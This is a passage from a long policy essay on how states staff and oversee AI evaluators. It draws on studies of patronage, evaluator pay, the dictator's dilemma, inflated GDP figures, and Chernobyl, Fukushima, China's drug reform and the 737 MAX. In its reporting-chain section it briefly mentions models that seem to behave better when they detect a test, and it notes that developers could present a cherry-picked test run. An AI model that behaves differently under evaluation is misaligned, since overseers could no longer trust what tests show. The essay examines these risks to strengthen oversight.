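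Under patronage, governors earned 10% more while connected, because they got better-paid colonies. The same colony raised 4% less revenue when its governor was connected, partly because connected governors granted more tax exemptions. Both gaps disappeared after 1930, when an independent board began to oversee appointments. An AI regulator whose chief owes the job to a friend in the ministry will probably grant more exemptions too. These favours would be harder to detect, because an AI regulator has no measure as simple as tax revenue.

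Patronage does not always drive out experts, however. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* describes how the US Steamboat Inspection Service, a safety regulator, got an expert head at the height of the patronage era. Politicians gave thousands of Post Office jobs to loyalists but assumed that an expert should run the steamboat service. Uhler, who was appointed to head it, had not known he was under consideration. One appointment is weak evidence, but it suggests that leaders may protect an agency if they see its work as technical. Whether they prefer loyal officials to competent ones also depends partly on how they want to receive bad news.

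Even well-protected officials may work less well when they disagree with their leaders. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched US federal personnel records with voter registrations and followed more than 15,000 procurement officers. They compared the same officers under presidents of their own party and of the other party. Cost overruns were higher under presidents of the other party, by about 1% of the initial contract value, or 6% of the average overrun. The effect was concentrated in large, uncertain contracts. Changes in officers' workloads or types of contract did not explain it, and surveys of federal staff suggest that lower morale was the cause.

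This effect is small and doesn't justify replacing officials after every election. In Kellogg Insight's *Civil Servants Often Work for Administrations They Disagree with Politically*, Spenkuch calls the benefits of insulating officials from politics obvious and well documented. AI evaluators could react more strongly than procurement officers, because their work is complex and many would have joined for the mission. If a government turned its safety institute into an office for promoting AI exports, all the staff could stay but put in much less effort.

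### High private pay and short-lived knowledge

Gailmard and Patty's argument fits AI less well than traditional administration. It concerns knowledge that loses at least some of its value when an official leaves government, such as familiarity with an agency's records and procedures. A tax official who masters an obscure customs code has few other potential employers, but someone who learns to break a model's safeguards can take that skill to any developer, often for several times the salary.

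The gap between government and private pay can remove an official's incentive to train. In the worked example, an official with five years' tenure and an 80% chance of influence gains 3.2 units a year from training. If the lower government salary costs the official 1 unit a year, the total return over five years is 11 and training is still worthwhile. If it costs 2 units a year, the return is 6, which is too low to justify training. Gailmard and Patty also conclude that if government pay falls far enough below private pay, the result is clerkship.

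Portable skills also benefit the state, because people acquire them without government help. An agency can hire engineers whom companies and universities have already trained, if it can afford them. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) accordingly find that the best rules for pay and promotion differ considerably depending on whether an agency's expertise has much value in the private sector.

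Technical knowledge about AI also goes out of date quickly. Suppose the value of an official's training halves every year, returning 4 units in the first year, then 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. With an 80% chance of influence, the five-year return is 6.2, well below the cost of 10. Even a job for life would raise the return only to 6.4, so job security no longer solves the problem. The agency can instead bear half the cost by providing paid study time, computing power and early access to models. The official's share then falls to 5, which makes training worthwhile again. The agency has to keep providing this support because staff need new training every year.

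Other knowledge goes out of date slowly. Knowing how to design a fair experiment, or remembering which developer left an awkward result out of its last filing, stays useful to an evaluator for a decade. Secure careers still help an agency keep this knowledge. An agency therefore needs some long-serving staff and some people who have recently built or attacked frontier models, and it will struggle to get both through ordinary civil service hiring.

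### Pay, secondments, contractors and universities

A special pay scale is the most direct remedy. Paying thirty evaluators $400,000 each above the normal rate would cost $12 million a year, which is very little next to the budget of a national AI programme. The greater difficulty is political. Ministers have to defend evaluators who earn more than they do, and colleagues who do equally demanding work on the normal scale may resent the difference. Gailmard and Patty point out that a government that outbids private employers will retain slackers, who care only about the money, along with zealots, so it has to test for commitment and skill when it hires. A special scale that covers engineers but not the lawyers and managers who make decisions can also leave the expertise-authority gap as wide as before.

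Secondments bring in people from companies or universities for a year or two, usually with a job to return to. Their knowledge is current, so the agency does not have to train them in the technical work. But two years is too short for them to want to learn how government works, as the 6.4 in the table suggests, and what they do learn leaves with them. Secondees are useful for designing and running tests, but permanent staff should make the decisions and keep the records. Divided loyalty is another drawback, especially if the home employer is a developer and still pays the salary. A government that steers its industry can tell firms to lend their engineers, while an industry-reliant government usually has to ask, but in both cases the home employer will decide on the engineer's next promotion.

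Contractors can start quickly, and an agency can hire them for one difficult test and let them go afterwards. But the agency still needs staff who can write the contract and recognise bad work. In studies of procurement, Best and colleagues found large differences between buyers even for simple goods, and Spenkuch and colleagues found that the costs of low morale were concentrated in complex contracts. A model evaluation is a very complex purchase, and an agency with no experts of its own might accept a polished report on the wrong risks. The contractor may also want work from the developers it tests, and it will keep much of the knowledge that the public paid for.

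An institute inside a university can avoid civil service pay rules and offer researchers long careers, freedom to publish and access to students. These conditions encourage staff to pursue new discoveries, but oversight also requires repeating the same dull tests on many versions of a model. Developers may be reluctant to share unreleased models with a university, and foreign students may lack the necessary security clearance. The institute is also further from the ministers who make decisions. If ministers follow its advice 40% of the time instead of 80%, its staff have less reason to learn what ministers need, even if their jobs are secure.

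These arrangements work best in combination, with a permanent core large enough to check everyone else's work. A small country might need only a dozen people in that core. Without them, adding secondees and contractors produces more reports that nobody in government can judge.

### Does hiring from industry invite capture?

Most people with recent experience of frontier models have worked for a developer, so an agency that wants their knowledge has to hire from the industry it oversees. Critics fear that this leads to regulatory capture, because a former employee may own shares in the company, have friends there or hope to go back. Even an honest one may have absorbed the company's view of which risks are serious, which rules about shareholdings can't change.

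The hope of returning to industry has mixed effects. Gailmard and Patty note that public service can raise an official's value to private employers. An evaluator who wants a job at a developer has a good reason to become very skilled, but also a reason not to delay that developer's most important launch.

Agencies that refuse to hire from industry are still exposed to its influence. If nobody on the staff has trained a large model, the agency has to ask the developer what a strange result means and can't tell whether the answer is complete. A former engineer may know to ask whether the company ran its safety tests on the version it plans to release or on an earlier one. Hiring such people gives the agency the closeness to firms that Evans's embedded autonomy calls for.

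Rules can limit some of the conflicts of interest that recruits from industry bring. An agency can make them sell their shares, keep them away from their former employer's models, impose a waiting period before they return to industry, and pair each of them with an evaluator from another background. These rules also deter applicants, especially a long waiting period, because knowledge in this field goes out of date within months. The five field studies do not test whether former industry staff are more lenient than other officials. An agency could find out by giving both groups models with planted faults and comparing what they report.

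On balance, the reply is stronger than the objection where an agency can hire from several rival developers, because a former employee of one company can examine another's models with little conflict of interest. The reply is much weaker in a country with a single national champion. Almost every experienced engineer there will have worked for the company the agency oversees, so a rule against reviewing a former employer's models would leave few experienced engineers to review them.

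## Does bad news reach the top in centralized systems?

When an evaluator at a state institute finds a dangerous fault in a new model, the warning may have to pass through a team leader, an institute director, a department head and a vice-minister before it reaches anyone who can stop the launch. If each of them passes bad news on intact four times out of five, the warning arrives 41% of the time. A second, independent route with the same odds would raise the chance that at least one warning arrives to 65%.

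People who pass bad news up a hierarchy have reasons to soften it. A director may have promised a launch by October, and a department head may have approved the funding. Where one hierarchy controls promotions, research money and most of the good jobs, an official who annoys a superior cannot make up for it by impressing somebody else. Companies have the same problem, but their employees can usually leave for a rival.

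Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local officials bury incidents when leaders demand stability and exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance. Leaders therefore can't correct for the distortion just by assuming that every report is too optimistic.

### The dictator's dilemma

The more power rulers have over people, the less they can learn from what people tell them. This is known as the dictator's dilemma, and the economist Ronald Wintrobe gave the best-known account of it in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). People who fear a ruler have good reason to profess support whether they feel it or not, so the ruler learns little from hearing it. Harsher punishment reduces open criticism, but the ruler can't tell whether people are less discontented or only more afraid.

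In Wintrobe's account, rulers use fear but also buy loyalty by paying supporters more than they could earn under anyone else. The extra pay makes supporters less likely to plot, but it gives them more to lose by bringing unwelcome news.

Wintrobe's dilemma concerns political support, but a technical measurement need not be political. An engineer can report a cracked pipe without seeming disloyal. The dilemma extends to AI safety when a finding reflects badly on the leadership, for example because the president has publicly promised that the model will launch this year.

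### Why an insecure ruler may prefer a weak adviser

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) why a ruler may not want advisers who are good at finding things out, even though appointing them could help solve the problem. In their model, a ruler appoints a vizier, or chief aide, knowing that a plotter may later try to win the aide over. A competent aide is better at telling whether the plotter is strong enough to succeed.

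A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works.

1. Three plotters in ten are strong. An aide who joins a successful plot gains 10 units, and one who joins a failed plot loses 10.
2. An incompetent aide cannot tell plotters apart, so joining one is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4. This aide always stays loyal.
3. A competent aide judges plotters correctly 90% of the time. When a plotter looks strong to this aide, the chance that the plotter really is strong is 79%, and joining is worth about +6. This aide sometimes defects, and 27% of plots succeed as a result.
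4. If a plot arises in only 2% of years, the competent aide adds about half a percentage point to the ruler's yearly risk of being overthrown. If a plot arises in half of all years, the aide adds 13.5 points.

A secure ruler may accept half a point of risk in return for better government. An insecure one will probably choose the incompetent aide, who is loyal because they can't tell when betrayal would benefit them. Everyone in the example acts rationally, and the ruler knows that the advice will be worse.

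In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists calls this a "toy model", like the simple pictures of the atom in school physics, and unsuited to precise forecasts. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) derives a similar trade-off from what subordinates could expect if the ruler fell. An able official whom any successor would employ has less reason to protect the current ruler.

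In a later paper, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2023), Egorov and Sonin add a feedback loop. Repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises the stakes of losing power, because a ruler who has jailed opponents can't expect to retire safely. With more at stake, the ruler puts more weight on loyalty and makes worse decisions. Egorov and Sonin argue that this can happen even in highly institutionalized autocracies.

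Evidence on growth suggests that institutions make a difference. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) separate autocracies in which parties, legislatures or armies constrain the leader from those in which one person or a small elite holds power. They find that the economic cost of autocracy is concentrated in the second group. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute gives Singapore under the People's Action Party as an example of the first group and Mobutu's Zaire as an example of the second. The study measures growth in GDP per head, and bad advice is only one possible cause of the second group's weaker growth.

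The loyalty argument also applies unevenly within a government. It is strongest for a security chief or an army commander, who could help remove the ruler. The head of an AI testing institute commands no troops, so even a nervous ruler might let an expert run it. The danger is greater one or two levels up, where a loyal minister with little technical knowledge decides which of the institute's findings the ruler sees.

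### What satellites show about official growth figures

Economic statistics give a rare chance to measure misreporting because they can be checked against satellite data, which statistics offices cannot edit. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares official GDP figures with satellite measurements of countries' brightness at night. It uses Freedom House's ratings of political freedom to measure autocracy and covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary.

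Comparing brightness between countries would be misleading, since a prosperous farming region can be dark. Martinez instead asked whether the same *increase* in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies. In simplified form, the regression is:

ln(GDP) = *a* × ln(lights) + *b* × autocracy + *c* × autocracy × ln(lights) + country and year effects

The logarithms let the equation compare percentage changes. The country effects remove lasting differences between countries, and the year effects remove changes that affect all countries at once, such as a new satellite. If autocracies and democracies reported growth equally honestly, *c* should be zero. It was positive, and its size implies that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so they report 2.7% growth when the true figure is 2%. After 20 years at these rates, the reported economy would be about 15% larger than the real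 one.

The main objection is that light and output may be related differently in autocracies for innocent reasons. An autocracy might grow through heavy industry, extend its electricity grid at a different pace, or have poor statisticians. The 2018 draft of *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2017) tested for economic structure, urbanization, access to electricity and statistical capacity, and none of them explained the gap. The pattern also fits deliberate exaggeration, since the gap was larger in years of low growth and before elections, and in poor countries it appeared only after their incomes had risen too high to qualify for certain foreign aid.

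Autocracies overstated the investment and government spending components of GDP, but not exports and imports, which trading partners also record. The Harris School of Public Policy quotes Martinez as saying that no third party can validate the investment and government spending numbers. Officials seem to exaggerate where they expect nobody to check.

The 35% figure is less certain. The draft estimated the inflation in the most autocratic regimes at 15% to 30%, using data from fewer countries and years. Night-time lights also track farming and thinly populated areas poorly. Researchers disagree about China, and several studies that Martinez cites find no exaggeration in its figures or even some understatement. The economist Ho Fai Chan and co-authors found that democratic governments also overstate growth, and that an overstatement of about 1% precedes a rise of about 0.5% in voters' support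 for the incumbent.

Inflated public figures also don't prove that leaders are misinformed, because a government can use different figures internally. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang told the US ambassador in 2007 that he followed electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because GDP figures were unreliable. Li, who later became China's premier, was running a province at the time.

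### The RBMK reactor before Chernobyl

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 is the usual example of a centralized system whose officials hid bad news from one another. The evidence is in INSAG-7, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the second report on the disaster by the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group. It revises the group's 1986 report, which relied on Soviet accounts, and includes a 1991 investigation by a Soviet commission.

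The reactor at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet design cooled by boiling water. Operators controlled the chain reaction with neutron-absorbing rods, raising them to increase power and lowering them to reduce it. Full insertion took 18 seconds. Two faults in the design mattered most. When more of the cooling water turned to steam, the reaction could speed up, which produced more steam. And when a fully raised rod began to descend, a graphite section below it first pushed water out of the lower core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so lowering the rods in an emergency shutdown could briefly increase power.

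Soviet engineers had found both faults years earlier, as the commission's account shows.

| Date | What came to light | Who knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1973 | Measurements showed that steam increased the reaction strongly as fuel burned up | Designers, plant operators and the regulator had the results | Richer fuel from 1976, but the problem remained |
| November 1975 | An accident at the Leningrad plant pointed to the design | A ministry commission and the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager | The institute wanted a faster shutdown system, but RBMK plants had none in 1986 |
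| 1980 | A study found that having fewer rods in the core made the reactor less stable, and that low power could distort the reaction | The design institute | No ban on running at low power |
| Late 1983 | Tests at Ignalina and at Chernobyl's own Unit 4 showed that shutdown rods could raise power | The chief designer, the Kurchatov Institute and the commissions overseeing the tests | A 1984 letter told all RBMK plants to expect limits on raising rods, which never took effect |

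The operators on duty at Chernobyl in 1986 knew they should keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. They thought the rule was there to keep power evenly spread, and nobody had explained that breaking it could make an emergency shutdown dangerous. They broke it during a test, at a low power level that no rule prohibited. The advisory group still judged some of their decisions very poor, but it shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design.

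The commission attributes the silence less to frightened subordinates than the theory would suggest. Many engineers thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. The designers had not worked out how bad the consequences could be, partly because Soviet computers were outdated and adequate simulations became available only shortly before the accident. Senior designers kept insisting that the reactor was extremely safe. Managers put electricity production first, and bonuses and penalties encouraged plant staff to do the same. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design, an extreme form of dual mandate. After the accident at Leningrad, the official explanation was a manufacturing defect, and plant managers never learned the real cause.

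In this case bad news travelled upwards quite well, reaching the chief designer, the country's leading nuclear institute and at least one ministry commission, but it went no further. It did not reach the operators or pass from one plant to another. Less than six weeks after the disaster, the authorities announced a list of technical fixes, which the commission took as evidence that the designers had long understood what fixes were needed. But the Soviet delegation to the international meeting in Vienna that August left out the fault in the rods and blamed the operators.

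Some of the physics is still in dispute. In Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, rejected the group's claim that fast-flowing coolant had started to boil at the bottom of the core. He had gone to prison for his part in the accident and had an obvious interest in the question. His objection does not affect the record of who knew about the rods.

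### How a central government can check its own officials

Central governments know that their subordinates mislead them, and some have acted to stop it. The best evidence is from China. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) examines the effects of the central government's decision to automate air pollution monitoring. City officials had previously collected and reported the readings, and their superiors judged them partly on the results. From 2012, new monitors sent the readings to the central government in real time, and the public could see them too.

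Cities automated their monitoring on different days, which allowed the researchers to compare readings just before and just after the switch. They ran 654 comparisons. Reported levels of PM10 (particles small enough to inhale) rose 35% immediately and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no matching jump, so the air had not changed. If the new readings were accurate, the old ones had shown only about three-quarters of the true pollution. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests residents had been protecting themselves too little.

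This is stronger evidence than the night-lights study because slow changes in a city's economy can't produce a jump on a particular day. Some of the difference may reflect poor manual measurement instead of lying, but either way, leaders in Beijing received inaccurate data. An autocratic government found a distortion in its own reporting and removed much of it within a few years, without elections or a free press. Central direction helped because Beijing could order every city to install the monitors.

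Automated monitoring did not stop local officials from tampering with data. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into monitors to lower the readings, and a court later sent them to prison. Automation also works less well when a person has to enter the data. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China built an online system through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to the national disease centre. *The New York Times* reported in March 2020 that in the first weeks of COVID-19, hospitals in Wuhan deferred to local health officials, who kept early cases out of the system.

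Journalists are another source of information from outside the chain of command. Peter Lorentzen's *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014) models why an autocratic government would allow any investigative reporting. In the model, the central government wants to catch corrupt or incompetent local officials but can't watch them all, and reporters can help. But too many exposés show discontented citizens how many others feel the same way, which makes a revolt easier to organize. The government's best policy is therefore to permit some reporting on lower officials, and less of it when social tension is high.

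Lorentzen's argument explains why a newspaper that would never criticize the Politburo can criticize a county government. Chinese leaders also receive confidential reports from state journalists, which provide some of the same information without the political risk. But tolerated criticism predictably covers local failures better than failures of central policy, and it shrinks in a crisis, when leaders may need the information most.

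### Central direction without autocracy, and secrecy without central direction

The dictator's dilemma and the loyalty-competence model are about rulers who can punish critics and fear losing power by force, so they do not apply in the same way to a democracy that directs its industry. In the draft of the night-lights study, the excess growth was larger in countries without an elected legislature or a national constitutional court, which suggests checks on the executive matter. It was also larger in countries with a history of communist government, but those governments combined central planning with autocracy, so this result can't separate the effects of the two.

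A case from South Korea shows how additional routes can bring out news that a hierarchy suppresses. In February 2012 the Kori-1 nuclear reactor lost all power for 12 minutes, and managers concealed it. The news came out a month later, after a Busan city councillor overheard people discussing it in a restaurant and began asking questions. Hierarchies commonly fail this way, but here an elected politician could pursue the rumour and newspapers could print it. This safeguard is fragile. Japan also had a free press and courts, but they did not get its nuclear industry to deal with known weaknesses before the Fukushima accident.

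Bad news can also fail to reach the top in systems that rely on industry. A developer can treat a failed safety test as a trade secret, and its employees may own shares that would fall in value if the result became public. In 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. Governments can also classify findings about weapons or cyberattacks. There may be good reasons to keep the details from attackers, but classification also keeps them from most of the scientists who could spot a mistake.

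### Which reports of AI failure would travel upwards?

The evidence suggests that officials pass a report upwards when leaders want it, when somebody else can check it, and when nobody in the reporting chain is to blame for the problem it describes. This leads to the following predictions for a centrally directed autocracy.

| Report | Would it reach national leaders? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot criticizes the leadership | Quickly | Leaders have asked for such reports, and anyone can check by typing a question |
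| A foreign model has a dangerous fault | Quickly | No official in the chain is responsible |
| A small firm or a city agency breaks a safety rule | Usually | The centre can punish it without embarrassing itself |
| A flagship model fails a test just before a national deadline | Late, or in softened form | Several officials have promised success |
| Evaluators approved a model that later proved dangerous | Rarely, unless an outsider finds out | The evaluators would be reporting their own mistake |
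| A model seems to behave better when it detects a test | Rarely | The evidence is ambiguous, and each official can interpret it in favour of launch |

The last three reports matter most for frontier safety. Leaders would also find it hard to notice that they were missing, because they would expect no such reports if the models were safe. In a centrally directed democracy, the reports would meet similar resistance inside the ministry, but an opposition politician, a court case or a leak might make them public. In an industry-reliant system, they would more often never leave the company. Rivals and former employees may reveal some faults, but they are unlikely to know the results of private tests on an unreleased model.

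A central government could repeat its success with air pollution by making developers' systems send raw test results, records of computing use and records of serious incidents directly to a national body, before any manager edits them. This would probably work for simple quantities, such as how often a model refuses a dangerous request. It would work less well for risks that nobody yet knows how to measure, or for models that recognize when they are being tested. Reports of those risks depend on an evaluator writing down a suspicion, much as the Wuhan system depended on doctors entering cases. The evaluator needs a way to report it without going through their immediate superior, and a reason to believe that doing so won't end their career.

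The Chernobyl record shows that warnings must also travel down from the top. A national AI body that learns of a dangerous behaviour in one model has to tell the engineers who run similar models, including those at competing firms and in local governments. Secrecy makes this difficult under any regime. In a centralized one, a single order could spread the warning within a day, but only if the officials who know about the fault consider it serious enough to admit.

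## What do nuclear, aviation and medicines regulation show?

Governments have overseen reactors, aircraft and medicines for decades, and they have failed under both central direction and reliance on industry. The four cases below include one failure and one mostly successful case from each kind of regime. They can show who understood the danger, who had the power to act, and whether the experts' knowledge reached the people in charge, but a selection like this can't show how often either arrangement works.

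### Fukushima and the regulator inside the ministry

After the oil shocks of the 1970s, Japan made nuclear power a national goal and left private utilities to build and run the reactors. Their regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the economy ministry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out the power for its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

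The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) calls the accident "manmade". Some people at the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had foreseen it, and *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) uses court records to reconstruct what they knew. In spring 2008 a calculation for TEPCO's tsunami engineers showed that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the site, which was only 10 metres above the sea. The engineers began to study a seawall and a breakwater. That July a senior executive, Sakae Muto, asked a professional society to research the question further and left the design assumptions unchanged. The engineers' manager later testified that he "lost heart". The tsunami in 2011 rose to about 14 metres at the site.

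NISA had the authority to overrule TEPCO. According to the National Diet of Japan, NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power, but it never required a defence against one. It let TEPCO postpone its own deadline for a seismic safety check from June 2009 to January 2016. It also told utilities that they need not plan for a total blackout, then asked them to write the justification. The Diet's commission blamed the regulators' lack of expertise as well as their ties to METI.

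Central direction may not have caused this. METI set the goal, but the utilities had the technical knowledge, and their lobbying federation used it to delay and weaken rules. Suzuki (2026), in *Creating the “shape of this country”*, adds that because private companies carried out a national policy, it was unclear whether the state or the company was responsible for an accident. The case is therefore evidence against having a state steer an industry it cannot check, and partly against relying on industry.

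### What Japan's independent regulator changed

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), attached to the Environment Ministry. One reason for the change, according to the founding law as translated by the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2012), was the problem of one organisation both promoting and regulating nuclear energy. The NRA's five commissioners serve five-year terms, and the prime minister needs the consent of both houses of the Diet to appoint them or to dismiss one for misconduct. The 10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022) notes that the NRA can apply new standards to old reactors, order a plant to stop, and cancel the licence of an operator that disobeys.

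In November 2024 the regulator used these powers against an operator's wishes when it ruled that the Tsuruga 2 reactor could not restart. World Nuclear News' *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules* (2024) reports that expert panels concluded in 2013 and again in 2015 that an active fault ran beneath the reactor building. The ruling was slow, but the reactor stayed shut in the meantime.

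Expertise was harder to create by law. An IAEA review team found in 2016 that the NRA was independent and transparent but needed more technical competence. Suzuki argues that its independence turned into isolation. He says the NRA sets detailed "homework", the utilities complete it, and neither side looks for dangers it doesn't cover. The 10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident describes examiners who wanted emergency fire engines chained down to stop them toppling in an earthquake, although removing the chains could delay the response to an emergency.

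Other critics think the NRA is still too close to industry. *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), published by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, found staff on secondment from regulated companies in the NRA's licensing departments, though they were a small share of its 1,064 employees and could not handle their own employer's applications. Both criticisms may be right, since an agency can be stiff in its formal dealings with companies and still need their engineers. The separation also weakened in 2023, when a law moved the rules on how long reactors may operate back under METI's control.

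The NRA's independence did not stop it from accepting a manipulated estimate of the strongest earthquake the Hamaoka plant might face. The plant's owner, Chubu Electric, said that it had calculated 20 possible earthquake waves and used the one closest to the average. Its staff had actually chosen the wave they wanted and then added the other 19 to fit, according to Xinhua's *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026). The NRA accepted the resulting figure in September 2023, after nine years of review. Outside investigators have since confirmed false explanations, concealment or other misconduct in at least 208 of 225 suspect evaluations.

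World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that the falsification had begun by about 2012 and that senior managers dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021. A whistleblower then went to the regulator, the NRA. It investigated for months and suspended its review in December 2025, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). Chubu has withdrawn its restart applications, and its president and chairman have resigned. According to 张's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026), Japanese media reported on 1 December 2026 that the NRA's secretariat had put the case in the most serious of four categories.

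In 2000 an inspector told the ministry that TEPCO had falsified inspection records at Fukushima Daiichi. Officials passed the inspector's name to TEPCO, and the public heard nothing for two years. The NRA was no better than the ministry at spotting false data on paper, but it gave an insider a safer way to report it. An AI developer could do what Chubu did by choosing a flattering test run and building a sample around it. An evaluator who saw only the finished report would probably accept it.

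### China's medicines review after 2015

China's medicines regulator had the opposite problem from NISA's. It had clear authority but too few people to review applications. *Obstacles and opportunities in Chinese pharmaceutical innovation* reports that applications waited an average of 12.3 months before a standard review began. By September 2015 the backlog had reached 22,000 applications, according to *Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021*. The agency had fewer than 200 reviewers, which meant more than 110 applications for each. The agency also had a history of corruption. Its former head, Zheng Xiaoyu, was executed in 2007 for taking bribes from drug companies.

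The State Council, China's cabinet, ordered an overhaul in August 2015. That May, the regulator had already raised the application fee for a new domestic drug from a few tens of thousands of yuan to 624,000 yuan (about $100,000), which brought in money and discouraged frivolous applications. The regulator expanded its review staff to roughly 700 by 2018 and hired people with foreign experience, including a chief scientist who had worked for many years at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It also created a fast track for priority drugs and let companies start some simple studies of generic drugs after notifying it, without waiting for approval.

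In its boldest step, the regulator told the companies behind 1,622 pending applications to check their own clinical trial data, warned that inspectors would follow, and threatened penalties for fraud. Companies withdrew most of these applications, which suggests they had little trust in their own data. A regulator without much power to punish could not have removed bad applications so easily.

| Measure | Before the reform | After the reform |
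|---|---|---|
| Review staff | Fewer than 200 | About 700 by 2018 |
| Applications outstanding | 22,000 (September 2015) | About 4,500 from the end of 2017 |
| Speed | 12.3 months' average wait before a standard review began | More than 90% of decisions within the official time limit in 2018 |

The speed figure for 2018 comes from *Review time of oncology drugs and its underlying factors*. Companies can also now expect an answer on a proposed clinical trial within 60 working days. Of the four, this is the best example of what central direction can do. After deciding to fix the agency, the government gave it money, staff and new rules, and the queue disappeared within about three years.

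Much less is known about whether the reviews are any good. In 2017 the regulator joined the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common technical rules for drug trials and applications. *Regulatory reforms and the impact on overseas new drug accessibility in China* describes this as a major step towards international standards. Since then, FDA reviews of drugs from China have provided a partial check on individual decisions. In 2022 the FDA refused to approve sintilimab, a cancer drug that China had approved, partly because the company had tested it only on patients in China. In 2023 the FDA approved another Chinese cancer drug, toripalimab.

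Inspection problems persisted after reviews became faster. In 2018 officials discovered that the vaccine maker Changchun Changsheng had falsified production records and sold substandard vaccines for children. Bi Jingquan, who had led the review reform, lost his post over the scandal. In January 2025 doctors noticed that trial data for some generic drugs matched the figures for other products, and the review centre blamed editing errors. Outsiders could spot the matches only because the centre had published the data.

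The reform also had unusual advantages. Companies wanted faster reviews and would pay for them. Leaders could measure the queue every month, much as South Korea's planners could measure exports, although there is no way to count the dangerous drugs that a hurried reviewer misses.

### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees certify parts of their own aircraft. These employees know the designs best, and the agency cannot hire enough engineers to repeat all their work. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that repeating it would take about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion. For Boeing, the system worked roughly as follows.

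1. Boeing proposed certification plans, which listed the safety rules for each part of the aircraft and how it would show that it met them.
2. The FAA decided which plans to review itself and which to hand to a special unit inside Boeing.
3. Boeing employees in that unit checked the designs and tests and approved them on the FAA's behalf.
4. The FAA reviewed the rest, supervised the unit and issued the certificate.

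The FAA had once appointed these engineers individually, and they reported to it directly. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to its managers. The unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw it.

*The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes the MAX as the 12th derivative of the 737. Boeing therefore sought an amendment to an existing certificate, and reviewers concentrated on what had changed. One change was MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power over the tail and let it act at lower speeds, but key FAA engineers did not learn of this. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both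 planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing itself had the expertise. In a simulator session in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result would have been catastrophic. Members of the certification unit knew about this and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators obtained, 39% of the unit's members who responded said they perceived undue pressure. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the causes. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) shows that the committee's Democratic majority staff also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

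Delegation does not explain everything. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. The agency had this evidence and the authority to ground the aircraft, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, two days before the FAA did. Central direction probably made that easier, but so did the manufacturer being American.

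A law passed in December 2020 restored some of the FAA's control. The agency must now approve each member of a company's unit and assign them FAA advisers. Managers who interfere with the members' work face penalties, and the FAA cannot delegate the review of certain critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The law kept delegation, and in 2024 an expert panel created under it still found that Boeing's structure left room for retaliation against members of the unit. In January of that year, a fuselage panel blew off a MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it, a manufacturing failure that better design review would not have caught.

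### How American nuclear utilities came to police each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and by the end of the year the utilities had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's teams, which include engineers on loan from other utilities, spend roughly two weeks at each plant about every two years. They watch operators at work and then grade the plant from 1 to 5.

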